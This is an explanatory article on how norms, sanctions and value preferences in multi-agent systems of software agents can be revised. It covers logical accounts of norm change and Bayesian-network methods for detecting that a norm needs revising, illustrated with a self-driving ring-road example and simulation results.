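# Changing norms and values in software agents while keeping the system to its purpose

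## What are norms, values and purposes in a system of software agents?

Software agents are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals, often on behalf of a person or an organisation. When many agents share one environment, as self-driving cars share a road, their designers usually give them norms, which are explicit statements of what an agent must, may or must not do in given conditions. Norms reflect values, such as safety or privacy, by which people judge how well things are going. Norms and values both go out of date. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence that uses the idea of social norms to coordinate programs, have worked for two decades on methods for revising norms. A smaller and younger body of work covers how to revise the weight that agents give to values. Either kind of revision can also make a system serve its purpose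 less well, the purpose being what its owners set it up to do.

### Agents, principals and the systems they form

A driverless taxi is an agent because its software picks the lane and the speed. Its principal is the party it acts for, which answers for what it does. Traffic rules written for human drivers can leave it unclear who the principal is. In San Bruno, California, a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers, and the Miami Herald quoted a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on the "gap" in how the rules handled such violations. Since 1 July 2026, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car can issue a notice to the manufacturer.

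*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) compares the relation between a principal and its agent to that between a business owner and an accountant. The accountant prepares the government filing, but the owner bears the consequences if the filing breaks the rules, unless the accountant has violated the rules of accountancy. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) adds that a principal is accountable for more as it delegates more autonomy to its agent.

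A multi-agent system is a set of autonomous agents that interact in a shared environment. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) uses the example of smart traffic, where cars and traffic lights act separately and their combined behaviour produces jams or free flow.

A sociotechnical system also includes the people and organisations that work with the agents under shared norms. *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (Singh, 2013) uses the example of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $400 million project funded for thirty years. Oceanographers, teachers, laboratories and members of the public share underwater vehicles, buoys and datasets through it, and no participant has authority over the others. Singh expected nearly all of the technology to become obsolete within the project's lifetime, and users'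 needs to keep changing. He therefore based the system's design on norms, which can outlast any particular software.

### Norms, sanctions, values and value preferences

One of Singh's norms requires a researcher to put an instrument into power-save mode at the end of an experiment. *Engineering the emergence of norms*, a 2017 review by Haynes, Luck and colleagues, explains that breaking a norm, unlike breaking a convention, carries a risk of punishment. This punishment is called a sanction. In the California case, the sanction can be severe. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV investigates after each notice, and that a manufacturer unable to fix the problem may lose its operating permit.

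A value is a general standard for judging outcomes as better or worse. A norm such as "do not share a patient's records without consent" serves the value of privacy. Ajmeri and colleagues describe values as intrinsic motivators and norms as extrinsic ones, usually specified by an organisation. They note that people broadly share the same values but rank them differently. That ranking, or the weights behind it, is a value preference. Two hospital patients may both care about privacy and family ties, but only the one who puts family first will want relatives to see the test results. Preferences also change, and *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that culture and significant life experiences influence a person's values, while context influences how much each value counts in a given decision.

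The difference between norms and values has a mathematical side, which Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, set out. An agent either complies with a norm or violates it, so checking compliance gives a yes or a no. An action promotes a value to some degree, so values call for comparison. Let *s* be the situation, *a* an action, *v*(*s*, *a*) the degree to which the action promotes a value, and *AR* the acceptable region, meaning every combination of situation and action that the norms leave open. The agent then picks

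$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a}\; v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

If a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h and the speed limit is 50, the norm rules out 70. If the value is punctuality, the car then chooses 50, the faster remaining speed. When the norms rule out every action, they conflict, and someone has to decide which norm to set aside.

### Making a violation impossible, or making it costly

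The formula describes an agent committed to its norms. Many agents have no such commitment, and a designer then has two ways to influence them. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of keeping cars off a road, either by closing it or by fining the cars that enter. Closing the road is regimentation, which makes the violation impossible. Fining the cars is enforcement, which leaves the choice to the agent but penalizes the violation. Enforcement replaces the constraint in the formula with a penalty, which is weighed against the value of the forbidden action. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the choice between regimentation and enforcement as a design problem in its own right.

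Regimentation is often the safer option where the designer controls the whole mechanism. Noriega and colleagues illustrate its limits with a bank. The bank can program its accounts so that none is ever overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because that happens outside its software. They also observe that a constraint nobody can break is closer to a physical law than to a norm.

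The other main reason for choosing enforcement is that agents sometimes need to break a norm. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of an agent that needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency, which a regimented limit would prevent. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher bound not to publish alone finds a severe algae bloom in Chesapeake Bay and reports it to the press. The sanctioning process excuses her because she acted to protect public health. Haynes and colleagues argue more generally that agents constrained too tightly cannot solve problems the designer did not foresee.

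Enforcement requires somebody to watch for violations, and a weak sanction deters nobody. Regimentation can also be evaded, at least where people are involved. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the record of a 2025 seminar by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, mentions smokers who take the batteries out of a smoke detector. It also describes a town that puts up a speed sign outside a school and, when drivers ignore it, builds a speed bump. Many working systems combine the two methods. Online marketplaces, for instance, hard-wire much of the transaction and leave some norms open to violation. Enforcement also helps anyone who later has to revise a norm, because violations leave a record of where the agents' behavior conflicts with it.

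### A ring road for self-driving cars

A constructed example, with invented numbers and a setting adapted from Dell'Anna and colleagues, illustrates the remaining terms. A city council runs a 10-kilometre ring road for self-driving cars only. The road's intended purpose, meaning what the council set it up to do and for whom, is to move the city's people safely. Nobody can measure that directly, so the council uses two system objectives, which are measurable conditions on the system as a whole: the average lap should take no more than 15 minutes, and there should be no more than two crashes a week. There is one norm: no car may exceed 50 km/h, and the fine for doing so is €100. Cameras catch every violation.

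Each car acts for a principal, and the principals share three values but weigh them differently. The table shows how three principals each divide ten points among those values.

| Principal | Safety | Punctuality | Clean air | Most they would pay to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with children on board | 6 | 2 | 2 | €10 |
| Courier | 2 | 7 | 1 | €80 |
| Resident beside the road | 3 | 2 | 5 | €0 |

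The arrangement works at first. Nobody on the road would pay €100 to speed, so every car keeps to the limit, a lap takes about 12 minutes, and there is roughly one crash a week.

### How a fixed norm fails

Then a new housing estate doubles the evening traffic. The cars still obey, but the gaps between them are now so short that crashes rise to four a week. The council could lower the limit to 40 km/h, but a lap at that speed takes 15 minutes even without delays, which would use up the whole travel-time allowance. Dell'Anna and colleagues designed their version of the road to present this difficulty. They varied traffic density and whether there was an obstacle, which gives four contexts, and they argue that designers can hardly write in advance a norm that meets the objectives in all of them.

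A change of drivers can do the same damage even if the road stays the same. Suppose an airport taxi firm sends in 500 cars whose principals would pay €150 to save a few minutes. The cars will keep speeding, and their principals will keep paying the fine. The 2019 model gives each type of agent a maximum budget for breaking a norm. In one example, 60% of the agents would pay up to 2 units, 30% up to 3, and 10% nothing. A sanction of 1 leaves 90% of them with a reason to violate the norm, and a sanction of 4 leaves none. These shares are upper bounds on how many agents will violate it, since a car stuck in a jam cannot speed whatever its principal would pay. Whether a fine works therefore depends on who is driving, and a fine that a council set for couriers may not deter airport taxis.

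The objectives may change as well. Suppose a school opens beside the ring road, and the council lowers the crash limit from two a week to one a month. A norm that met the old limit can become inadequate even though nothing on the road has changed. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) give changing objectives as one reason for revising norms from data.

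The hardest failure to notice begins when the principals' values change. Several parents learn that their children have asthma, and move three of their ten points from safety to clean air. Laps and crashes stay within their limits, so the council sees nothing wrong in its figures, yet the speed norm no longer serves what these parents care about most. Sileno and Zurek allow for this kind of failure. They warn that norms may fail to promote the values that regulation is meant to promote, and conclude that checking the norms has to be a continuing task.

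Paris made a similar change on a real ring road, cutting the limit from 70 to 50 km/h from October 2024, according to Airparif's *Réduction de la vitesse et voie réservée sur le Boulevard Périphérique* (2025). The stated aims were less noise and less air pollution, as The Connexion's *Paris mairie publishes first results from ring road speed drop* reported at the time. The city's planning agency, Apur, compared March to June 2025 with the same months of 2024 and found 11% fewer traffic jams and 10% fewer accidents, with average speed down 9% by day and 18% at night. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the new limit, because traffic had also fallen by 5% and the city had meanwhile reserved a lane for car-sharing, public transport and taxis.

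### When the revision itself is the problem

These are reasons to change norms readily, perhaps automatically, but an automatic change can be a mistake. Suppose the council uses a program to adjust the speed limit so that there are fewer violations. With the taxis on the road, four cars in ten are speeding. The program raises the limit to 90 km/h, and violations almost disappear. The taxis' principals are pleased, and a lap takes under seven minutes, but there are six crashes a week. In this case, at least, the council can detect the mistake by checking the crash objective.

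Another revision could satisfy both objectives and still stop the road from doing its job for a large part of the city. The cars already on the road propose closing half of the entry ramps every evening, and the council agrees. Laps get shorter, crashes fall, and no car on the ring complains. But 4,000 of the 10,000 people who used to travel on the road each evening can no longer get onto it.

A working group of seven researchers at Dagstuhl Seminar 25271, held in 2025 at the Schloss Dagstuhl computer science centre in Germany, asked three general questions about computational change. According to the account edited by De Vos and colleagues, the group asked how norms and value preferences can change at all, how norms can change and still stay "within the boundaries and objectives of the intended system", and how the system can remain fit for purpose. On the ring road, the 90 km/h limit fails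 on the second question. The closed ramps fail on the third, and would do so even if every objective the council had written down were satisfied.

The group assigned norm revision to the organisation that specifies the norms, and value revision to each agent. The council may therefore alter the limit or the fine. An agent may reorder its values, or strengthen or weaken a preference, taking account of the norms in force and the human it represents. The courier's car, for example, might start giving clean air three points instead of one. The group found plenty of earlier research on norm change, less on value change, and very little on how each drives the other. In the group's 2026 follow-up, Ajmeri and colleagues set the aim of guiding a system towards "value-norm equilibrium", in which values and norms are aligned.

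In its first question, the group wrote "norms and values" but specified in brackets that it meant value preferences rather than values. This fits the view that people largely share their values but rank them differently, though some philosophers, including Ibo van de Poel, hold that values themselves change. It also simplifies the computing problem, because a program can shift points between safety, punctuality and clean air without inventing a new standard of what is good. However, the program can only shift points among values already on the list. The ring-road table has no column for quiet, so if residents start to mind the noise, somebody must add one before the ten points can reflect their concern.

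## What exactly happens when a norm is changed?

The council that runs the ring road can change its speed norm by setting a different limit, exempting ambulances, extending the limit to nearby streets, raising the fine or dropping the norm altogether. Some researchers describe such a change as an edit to a text, others as a change in what drivers may do, and others as a logical operation on the whole body of norms. These accounts differ most in what they imply for a driver who broke the norm before it changed.

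### Four edits to a rule

In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (2011), Corapi, Russo and colleagues revise norms that a designer has written as a logic program, a list of rules that each draw a conclusion from some conditions. The ring-road norm, for example, might be written as "a car is in violation if it is on the ring road and going faster than 50 km/h". Every revision consists of one or more of four edits.

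| Edit | Result on the ring road |
|---|---|
| Delete a rule | There is no speed limit. |
| Add a rule with no conditions | The limit stays, and a second rule puts every car in violation. The council then narrows it with conditions such as "it has stopped" and "it is on the ring road". |
| Add a condition | With "and it is not an ambulance", ambulances may exceed 50 km/h. |
| Delete a condition | Without "it is on the ring road", the limit covers every road in the city. |

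The distance between two rule sets is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, and Corapi and colleagues prefer the revision with the smallest distance. Exempting ambulances has a distance of one. Lowering the limit from 50 to 40 has a distance of two, because the council deletes the condition "faster than 50 km/h" and adds "faster than 40 km/h". So does raising it to 120. A small distance keeps the text close to the one people know, but it is a poor guide to the effect on traffic. The method lets designers weight the edits differently, so a council could make large changes in speed count for more.

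### Relaxing and strengthening a norm

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, compare norms by the behaviour they forbid. They call one possible course of events in a system a path. On the ring road, a path might be that a car enters, speeds up to 60 km/h and leaves. Let *Viol*(*M*, *N*) be all the paths through a system *M* that violate at least one norm in the set *N*. Replacing *N* with a new set *N*ᴿ is a relaxation if

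$$Viol(M, N^R) \subset Viol(M, N)$$

so that the new norms forbid some of what the old ones forbade and nothing else. It is a strengthening if the inclusion runs the other way. Every other replacement is an alteration, which may free some paths while forbidding others. For a prohibition like the speed norm, deleting the rule or adding a condition normally relaxes it, and deleting a condition normally strengthens it.

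Relaxing a norm helps when obeying it prevents the system from meeting its objective. In one example, cars on a 10-kilometre road are fined €10,000 for exceeding 15 km/h, but the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. A car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes. In this model, a norm has a condition, a content, a deadline and a sanction, and the designer can relax any of the first three. Changing the content to 20 km/h cuts the trip to 30 minutes. Changing the deadline so that the norm ends halfway along the road also works, because a car that has spent 20 minutes on the first half can cover the rest in 15 by driving at 20 km/h. Changing the condition so that the norm applies only in heavy traffic helps at other times, but cars in heavy traffic remain as slow as before.

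Strengthening is meant for the opposite case, where violations prevent the objective from being met. In the example, the objective is to cap noise near a road where drivers often ignore a 50 km/h limit that carries a €5 fine. The designer could extend the limit until a car is a kilometre away from the road, so that drivers do not accelerate as soon as they leave it. The designer could instead allow only scooters on the road, assuming that no scooter can exceed 50 km/h. Both changes depend on obedience to the new norm from drivers who often ignored the old one.

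Dell'Anna and colleagues treat changes to the sanction separately. Raising the €5 fine to €10,000 keeps the same paths forbidden but makes them more expensive, which may work better when drivers ignore a norm. Lowering the fine on the 15 km/h road to €5 would encourage drivers to break the norm and so meet the travel-time objective.

Alterations are harder to judge. Suppose a road narrows, and a norm makes cars from the east wait for cars from the west. Swapping the two sides makes the cars from the west wait instead, so neither version is stricter, and the effect on the queues is hard to predict. The 2018 work contains definitions and examples but no experiments, and it assumes the system detects every violation.

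### Norms treated like beliefs

Norms also work in combination, so removing one can affect duties that nobody meant to change. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the logic of legal change, gives an example with two rules. One makes Brasília the capital of Brazil, and the other requires the federal administration to sit in the capital. A new rule puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro, which is consistent with either old rule alone but not with both together. The legislature has to give up the first rule, the second or both, and the text of the new rule doesn't specify which.

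Philosophers face the same difficulty when they study belief. A person believes that all European swans are white and that the bird in her trap is a Swedish swan. Then she sees that the bird is black. She has to drop one of her beliefs, and it seems reasonable to drop as little as possible. The standard theory of how to do this is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Alchourrón and Makinson started with changes to legal codes, but most later work applied the theory to beliefs.

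Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009), in *Normative Framework for Normative System Change*, brought AGM back to norms. They replaced each belief with a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that if *a* is true, *x* is obligatory. Let *K* be the set of all norms that follow from the written ones. AGM has three operations on such a set. Expansion, *K* + (*a*, *x*), adds a norm and whatever follows from it. Contraction, *K* − (*a*, *x*), removes a norm. Revision, *K* ∗ (*a*, *x*), adds a norm and removes whatever conflicts with it. Any reasonable way of carrying out an operation should meet certain conditions, called postulates. These are the six postulates for contraction, as Maranhão and colleagues state them for norms, where *out* means "everything that follows from".

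| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *out*(*K* − (*a*, *x*)) = *K* − (*a*, *x*) | The result includes everything that follows from it. |
| Inclusion | *K* − (*a*, *x*) ⊆ *K* | Removing a norm creates no new duties. |
| Vacuity | If (*a*, *x*) ∉ *K*, then *K* − (*a*, *x*) = *K* | Removing a norm that is not there changes nothing. |
| Success | (*a*, *x*) ∉ *K* − (*a*, *x*), unless (*a*, *x*) ∈ *out*(∅) | The norm is gone, unless it holds as a matter of logic. |
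| Recovery | If (*a*, *x*) ∈ *K*, then *K* ⊆ (*K* − (*a*, *x*)) + (*a*, *x*) | Putting the norm back restores everything lost with it. |
| Extensionality | If *out*({(*a*, *x*)}) = *out*({(*b*, *y*)}), then *K* − (*a*, *x*) = *K* − (*b*, *y*) | Two wordings of the same norm have the same effect. |

Revision needs no separate machinery. To introduce (*a*, *x*), the council first removes the opposite duty and then adds the new one:

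$$K * (a,x) = \big(K - (a,\neg x)\big) + (a,x)$$

If the council wants cars in the fast lane to drive above 50 km/h, for instance, it first removes whatever obliges them to stay at or below 50. The main postulates for revision require the result to contain the new norm and not the opposite duty, unless that duty follows from logic alone.

The analogy with beliefs fails in several places. One can negate a belief or join two beliefs with "and", but input/output logic, the logic of these pairs, has no "not" or "and" for whole norms. The formula above therefore uses (*a*, ¬*x*), a duty to do the opposite, in place of a negated norm. AGM's two further contraction postulates, which concern removing beliefs joined by "and", also have no direct counterpart for norms.

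The recovery postulate causes more trouble. Suppose the only written norm is to keep to 50 km/h whatever the weather, and the council removes the duty to keep to 50 in the wet. It must also remove the general norm, because the wet-weather duty follows from it. If the council still wants a limit in the dry, it must write a separate norm for that, so removing one duty means adding a rule. Suppose the council later restores the wet-weather duty. The recovery postulate then requires everything to be as it was before the removal.

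The simplest input/output logic does not restore the old position. In that logic, a norm applies only when the known facts establish its condition, so if nobody has reported the weather, neither the wet norm nor the dry one applies, and cars have no speed limit. A logic that reasons by cases does restore the old position, since the road is either wet or dry and the limit is 50 either way. Maranhão and colleagues report the general result that the first five postulates can hold together in the logic that reasons by cases, but not in the simplest one or in another that chains norms together. Many researchers have responded by dropping recovery, and the formula for revision works without it.

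Two sets of norms with the same consequences can diverge after the same edit, so the assumption that only consequences matter is also doubtful for norms. For example, one city might limit cars to 50 km/h on every "urban road" and define its ring road as an urban road. A second city might have both of those rules and a third that limits the ring road to 50 km/h by name. Drivers have the same duties in both cities, but if each city deletes the definition, the first ring road loses its limit and the second keeps it. Maranhão and colleagues make this point with Brazilian rules on the age of legal competence. A program that revises norms therefore has to work on the written rules, as the four edits do, and not only on a list of their consequences.

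### Repeal and annulment

AGM does not represent when a change takes effect, which matters a great deal to lawyers. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo distinguish two ways of removing a norm. Abrogation, or repeal, normally applies from the time of the change and leaves earlier effects standing. Annulment cancels all the norm's effects, including past ones. Usage of these terms varies between countries, and some repeals are partly retroactive.

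One of their examples shows how fine the distinctions can get. A 2006 rule classes anyone with an annual income below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 the legislature removes the first rule retroactively, sets a new threshold of €3,000, and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. If the removal is an annulment, a tenant who earns €4,000 loses her right to the house. If it is a retroactive repeal, lawyers may argue that she keeps the house but no longer counts as needy, and so gets no medical aid.

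Governatori and Rotolo found that belief revision could reproduce these patterns only in part. One method they tried lists everything that follows in a given case, removes an item, and creates new rules that yield the remaining list. Suppose the law taxes high incomes at the top rate, and Nino has a high income. Removing "Nino has a high income" leaves "the top rate applies", which the method turns into a rule that everybody pays the top rate, so correcting the evidence in one case changes the tax law.

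Working directly on the rules avoids that absurdity. If the program deletes a rule and recomputes the consequences, the rule's effects disappear unless another rule also supports them, as an annulment requires. But a repeal should leave past effects in place, and deletion removes them too. Alternatively, the program can keep the rule and add an exception that blocks it. This suits a partial exemption, but a norm that the legislature meant to remove then remains part of the law.

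Governatori and Rotolo address this by keeping two timelines, one for successive versions of the law and another, within each version, for the events to which it applies. Suppose the council annuls its speed norm on Wednesday. A car that did 60 km/h on Monday broke the limit under Monday's version of the law, but under Wednesday's version there was no limit on Monday. With an ordinary repeal, both versions would contain a limit on Monday, but Wednesday's would have none from Wednesday on. The model also lets a conclusion, such as "this driver owes €100", carry over from one version to the next after the rule behind it is gone. The first part of the work implemented this idea only partially. In a later journal version, they extend their logic with explicit times and report that it overcomes the difficulties they had met with belief revision.

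### Changing a norm in a running system

The same question about timing comes up in a running program, because the system holds both its norms and the obligations they have already created. In *Programming Norm Change* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2010), a designer writes norm-change rules that the system executes while it runs. Each rule specifies a circumstance and the replacement to make when it occurs. For example, the council might write a rule that replaces the limit of 50 km/h with 40 if there are more than two crashes in a week.

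A general norm on the ring road applies to any car that enters. When a car enters, the norm creates an obligation for that car, which lasts until it leaves. The designer can change the general norm, the existing obligations or both. If the new 40 km/h limit applies only to cars that enter from now on, cars already on the road keep the old limit of 50, and the two groups share the road until the older cars leave. If the new limit also applies to cars already there, a car that was lawfully doing 48 is now in violation, even though its speed hasn't changed.

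The choice matters just as much for debts. Suppose a courier's car travelled at 60 km/h on Monday, and the courier has until the end of the month to pay the €100 fine. On Wednesday the council removes the speed norm.

| How the council removes the norm | The courier's unpaid fine |
|---|---|
| Deletes the rule and works out all violations afresh | The fine disappears, because no remaining rule makes Monday's drive a violation. |
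| Contracts the set of norms, as in AGM | The fine disappears, because the duty to pay after speeding no longer follows for any date. |
| Repeals the norm from now on | The courier still owes €100. |
| Annuls the norm | The courier owes nothing, and drivers who have already paid can ask for their money back. |
| Runs a norm-change rule on the general norm only | The courier still owes €100, since that obligation already exists. |
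| Runs norm-change rules on the general norm and on existing obligations | The courier owes nothing if the rules cancel unpaid fines. |

A car that does 60 on Thursday incurs no fine in any of these cases. The first two rows show an easy mistake. A council that only wanted to stop issuing fines would also cancel the unpaid ones, unless its system had stored each fine as a separate record. Knowing that the change is a relaxation does not settle what happens to unpaid fines, because that definition compares only what the norms forbid before and after the change and does not cover existing debts.

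### Proving what will hold after a change

A designer would like to know such consequences before making the change. *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change*, by Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, provides a logic for this. Its central formula, [*n*]*φ*, means that *φ* holds after the designer adds norm *n* to the system. The system consists of states and actions that lead from one state to another, and the label *v* marks the states that count as violations.

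The logic adds a norm by making two copies of every state, one where the norm's effect is active and one where an action has repaired it. In Knobbout and colleagues' example, a railway station requires a travel subscription. After the update, a traveller who enters without one arrives in a state marked *v*, while a traveller who first buys a subscription moves to the repaired copy and can enter without the mark.

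They write a speeding norm as *n* = ({*speed*}, ⊤, +*v*, {*pay*}). Speeding switches the mark on, paying the fine switches it off, and ⊤ means that the norm applies in every state. To prove that a driver who speeds will be in violation, the designer rewrites the formula step by step until no norm is left in it:

$$[n]\,Do(speed)\,v \;\leftrightarrow\; Do(speed)\,[n'][n]\,v \;\leftrightarrow\; Do(speed)\,[n']\,v \;\leftrightarrow\; Do(speed)\,(\top \lor v)$$

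Because speeding triggers the norm, the first step can treat adding *n* and then speeding as equivalent to speeding first, then adding a norm *n*′ that switches the mark on immediately, and then adding *n* again. The second step drops *n*, because it has no effect until somebody speeds again. The third replaces "*v* holds after *n*′" with "⊤ or *v*", which is always true, so the proof is complete. If the driver speeds and then pays, the same method reduces the formula to *Do*(*speed*) *Do*(*pay*) *v*, which contains no norm. The driver then has the mark only if it would have been there without the norm.

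Since every formula reduces in this way to one without norms, a program can always determine whether it is valid. Knobbout and colleagues also show that the logic is sound and complete, meaning it proves every valid formula and no others.

The order of updates can matter. Suppose one norm marks every car as owing a fine, and another bars from the road every car that owes a fine. If the council adds them in that order, every car is barred. If it adds the ban first, no car is barred, because no car owes a fine yet and the later fines do not trigger the ban. One would expect a real legal code to apply both norms in either order, so a designer who uses this logic has to check the order.

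Its updates can also only add norms, as Dell'Anna and colleagues point out. To release the courier, the council would add a norm that removes the mark *v* everywhere, which would also cancel all unpaid fines. The logic has no ready operation for ending the norm while keeping the old debts. Deadlines are left for future work. The model also doesn't cover enforcement, so a proof can show which states count as violations but not whether drivers will slow down.

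The council could raise its limit to 90 km/h without breaking a rule in any of these accounts. The change takes two edits and simply relaxes the norm. It is compatible with the postulates, a norm-change rule could carry it out, and a designer could prove that driving at 80 no longer counts as a violation. But none of these steps would reveal the six crashes a week that made the new limit a mistake.

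## How can a system tell that a norm needs changing?

Only records of what happens on the road can reveal that kind of mistake. Cameras show whether cars obey the speed norm, while lap times and crash counts show whether the road meets its objectives. With these records and some knowledge of what the principals think of the norm, the council can make one of four diagnoses, each with a different remedy.

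| Diagnosis | On the ring road | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break the norm, and this does harm | Airport taxis speed and cause crashes. | Raise the fine or enforce the norm better. |
| Agents obey the norm, but the objective still fails | After the housing estate opens, lawful cars drive too close together and crash. | Change what the norm requires. |
| Agents break the norm, but the system meets its objective anyway | Cars ignore the limit at night, when the road is nearly empty. | Relax the norm or drop it. |
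| Agents obey the norm and it works, but it offends their principals' values | Laps and crashes are within limits, but parents of children with asthma now care more about clean air. | Consult the principals, then revise the norm or ask them to reconsider their priorities. |

A higher fine does nothing about crashes between cars that already obey the speed limit, so the council needs to know why crashes happen before it raises the fine. Counting violations and crashes is not enough, because a road can have many of both even if something other than speeding causes the crashes. The council also needs to know whether there are fewer crashes when cars obey the limit.

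### Learning from a running system

In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (2018), Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz proposed a program that learns this while the system runs. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from each quantity to those that may depend on it. The quantities are the context (such as day or night, good or bad weather), the norms (obeyed, violated or switched off) and the objectives (met or missed). Arrows run from the context to the norms and objectives, and from the norms to the objectives. The program uses data from the running system to fill in a table of probabilities for each quantity. The table for the crash objective, for instance, shows how often the road meets that objective on wet nights when cars obey the limit.

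The program waits until new data hardly change these probabilities. If the chance of meeting the objectives is then below the designer's threshold, the program finds the context where the system fails most often and examines the norms in force there. If the system does better with a norm switched off, the program drops or relaxes that norm. If the norm helps, but helps more when agents violate it, the program relaxes it. If the norm helps more when agents obey it, but they usually violate it when the objectives fail, the program strengthens or alters it. If they usually obey it in those failures, the program strengthens it or leaves it alone.

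In 2019, Dell'Anna and colleagues adapted the program to change only the fine, using estimates of each type of agent's budget for breaking the norm.

### A diagnosis worked out in numbers

Suppose the council divides busy evenings on the ring road into ten-minute periods. Crashes are too rare to count by the minute, so a period is a success if laps take no more than 15 minutes and no car has to brake hard to avoid another. The council wants at least 86% successes. For each car in each period, the program records whether the car obeyed the limit and whether the period was a success. Writing *O* for success, *ob* for obeying and *viol* for violating, the overall chance of success is

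$$P(O) = P(O \mid ob)\,P(ob) + P(O \mid viol)\,P(viol)$$

With the airport taxis on the road, 40% of the records are violations. The success rate is 90% in records where cars obey the norm and 50% in records where they violate it, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74. This is below the target, and the success rate is higher when cars obey, so the diagnosis is a harmful violation.

The 2019 program has two strategies for choosing a new fine. One, called synergy, moves to the nearest untried fine that should push violations in the right direction. The other, called sensitivity, also calculates how far violations have to move:

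$$\Delta P(viol) = \frac{0.86 - P(O)}{P(O \mid viol) - P(O \mid ob)} = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{0.50 - 0.90} = -0.30$$

Violations must therefore fall from 40% to 10%. Suppose taxis make up 30% of the cars and would pay up to €150, while chauffeur-driven cars make up 10% and would pay up to €300. A fine of €160 should stop the taxis and leave at most 10% of cars speeding, so the program selects it rather than the €310 fine that would stop everyone.

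Other figures lead to other diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Violations | Success when cars obey | Success when cars violate | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful violation | 40% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Obeyed but ineffective | 5% | 60% | 40% | 59% |
| Violated without harm | 40% | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| Obeyed and effective, values unknown | 2% | 93% | 60% | 92% |

For the ineffective norm, the formula gives a change of −1.35, which means the violation rate would have to fall by 135 percentage points, but it is only 5%. Even perfect obedience would bring the success rate to just 60%, so no fine would be enough, and the council has to change the limit itself.

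If cars seem to violate a norm without harm, the council should compare success when cars obey and when they violate before dropping it. If success were 99% when cars obeyed the speed limit and 85% when they violated it, the road would still beat its target with 40% of cars speeding. But the limit would be making the road safer, so dropping it would be a mistake.

The program would not start a revision for either of the last two rows, because it acts only when objectives fail. Its estimates of what principals would pay don't help with the last row either, because they predict how a principal will respond to a fine, not whether the principal thinks the limit is right.

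### How well the method did in traffic simulations

The 2018 experiment simulated traffic on 450 streets in the German town of Eichstädt. The norms determined which navigation service the self-driving cars used, and whether junctions had adaptive lights, fixed lights or priority lanes. A configuration assigned a set of norms to each of four contexts, which combined day or night with normal or extreme weather. The researchers tested 84 of the 20,736 possible configurations. They ran each search method from each of these 84 and counted the revisions needed to reach a configuration above a chosen threshold. Two algorithms used the Bayesian network, and three baselines searched among similar configurations without it.

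The 2019 experiment simulated a ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. Each of these four contexts had four possible fines, giving 256 configurations. Over six scenarios with different speed limits and mixes of drivers, the sensitivity strategy needed an average of 4.98 revisions and the synergy strategy 14.73, compared with 92.39 across the three baselines. Much of that gap is due to one baseline that averaged 209 revisions, while the best baseline averaged 31.

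*Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) extended the method to several norms at once. Dell'Anna's doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems* (2021), reports twelve experiments in which six strategies set fines for both speeding and driving too close. The most reliable strategy calculated the changes for both norms together. A simpler version calculated each change as if the other norm would stay the same, then changed both. In the hardest experiment, the simpler version needed 52 revisions on average, compared with 12 for the joint calculation.

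The thesis compares these strategies with random search but overstates how long random search takes. It gives the average for the hardest experiment as 98.8% of configurations, which is actually the share that fail, so only the unluckiest search would try that many. If *K* out of *N* configurations are good enough, a random search that never repeats a configuration takes (*N* − *K*)/(*K* + 1) revisions on average. The last column below applies this formula to a selection of the experiments.

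| Experiment | Good enough | Revisions using the network | Revisions by the baselines | Revisions at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, lowest threshold | 15 of 84 | 0.8 and 3.0 | 11.2 to 17.9 | 4.3 |
| City, middle threshold | 8 of 84 | 5.1 and 11.9 | 18.8 to 24.5 | 8.4 |
| City, highest threshold | 2 of 84 | 64.9 and 79.7 | 68.9 to 88.5 | 27.3 |
| Ring road, 8 m/s limit, evenly mixed drivers | 17 of 256 | 2.3 and 3.0 | 49.4 to 230.5 | 13.3 |
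| Ring road, 3 m/s limit, mostly cautious drivers | 10 of 256 | 14.1 and 50.0 | 28.9 to 236.4 | 22.4 |
| Two norms, easiest | 96 of 256 | 1.1 to 1.4 | none | 1.6 |
| Two norms, hardest | 3 of 256 | 12.2 to 52.3 | none | 63.3 |

The comparison is approximate because some of the published counts include returns to earlier configurations. Still, the baselines were clearly weak, and random search would have beaten them in every row that includes them. The network helped a lot in some cases, such as the 8 m/s ring road, and very little when good configurations were common. It did worse than chance with the highest threshold in the city. The two good configurations there were unlike the rest, and the algorithms tried similar configurations first.

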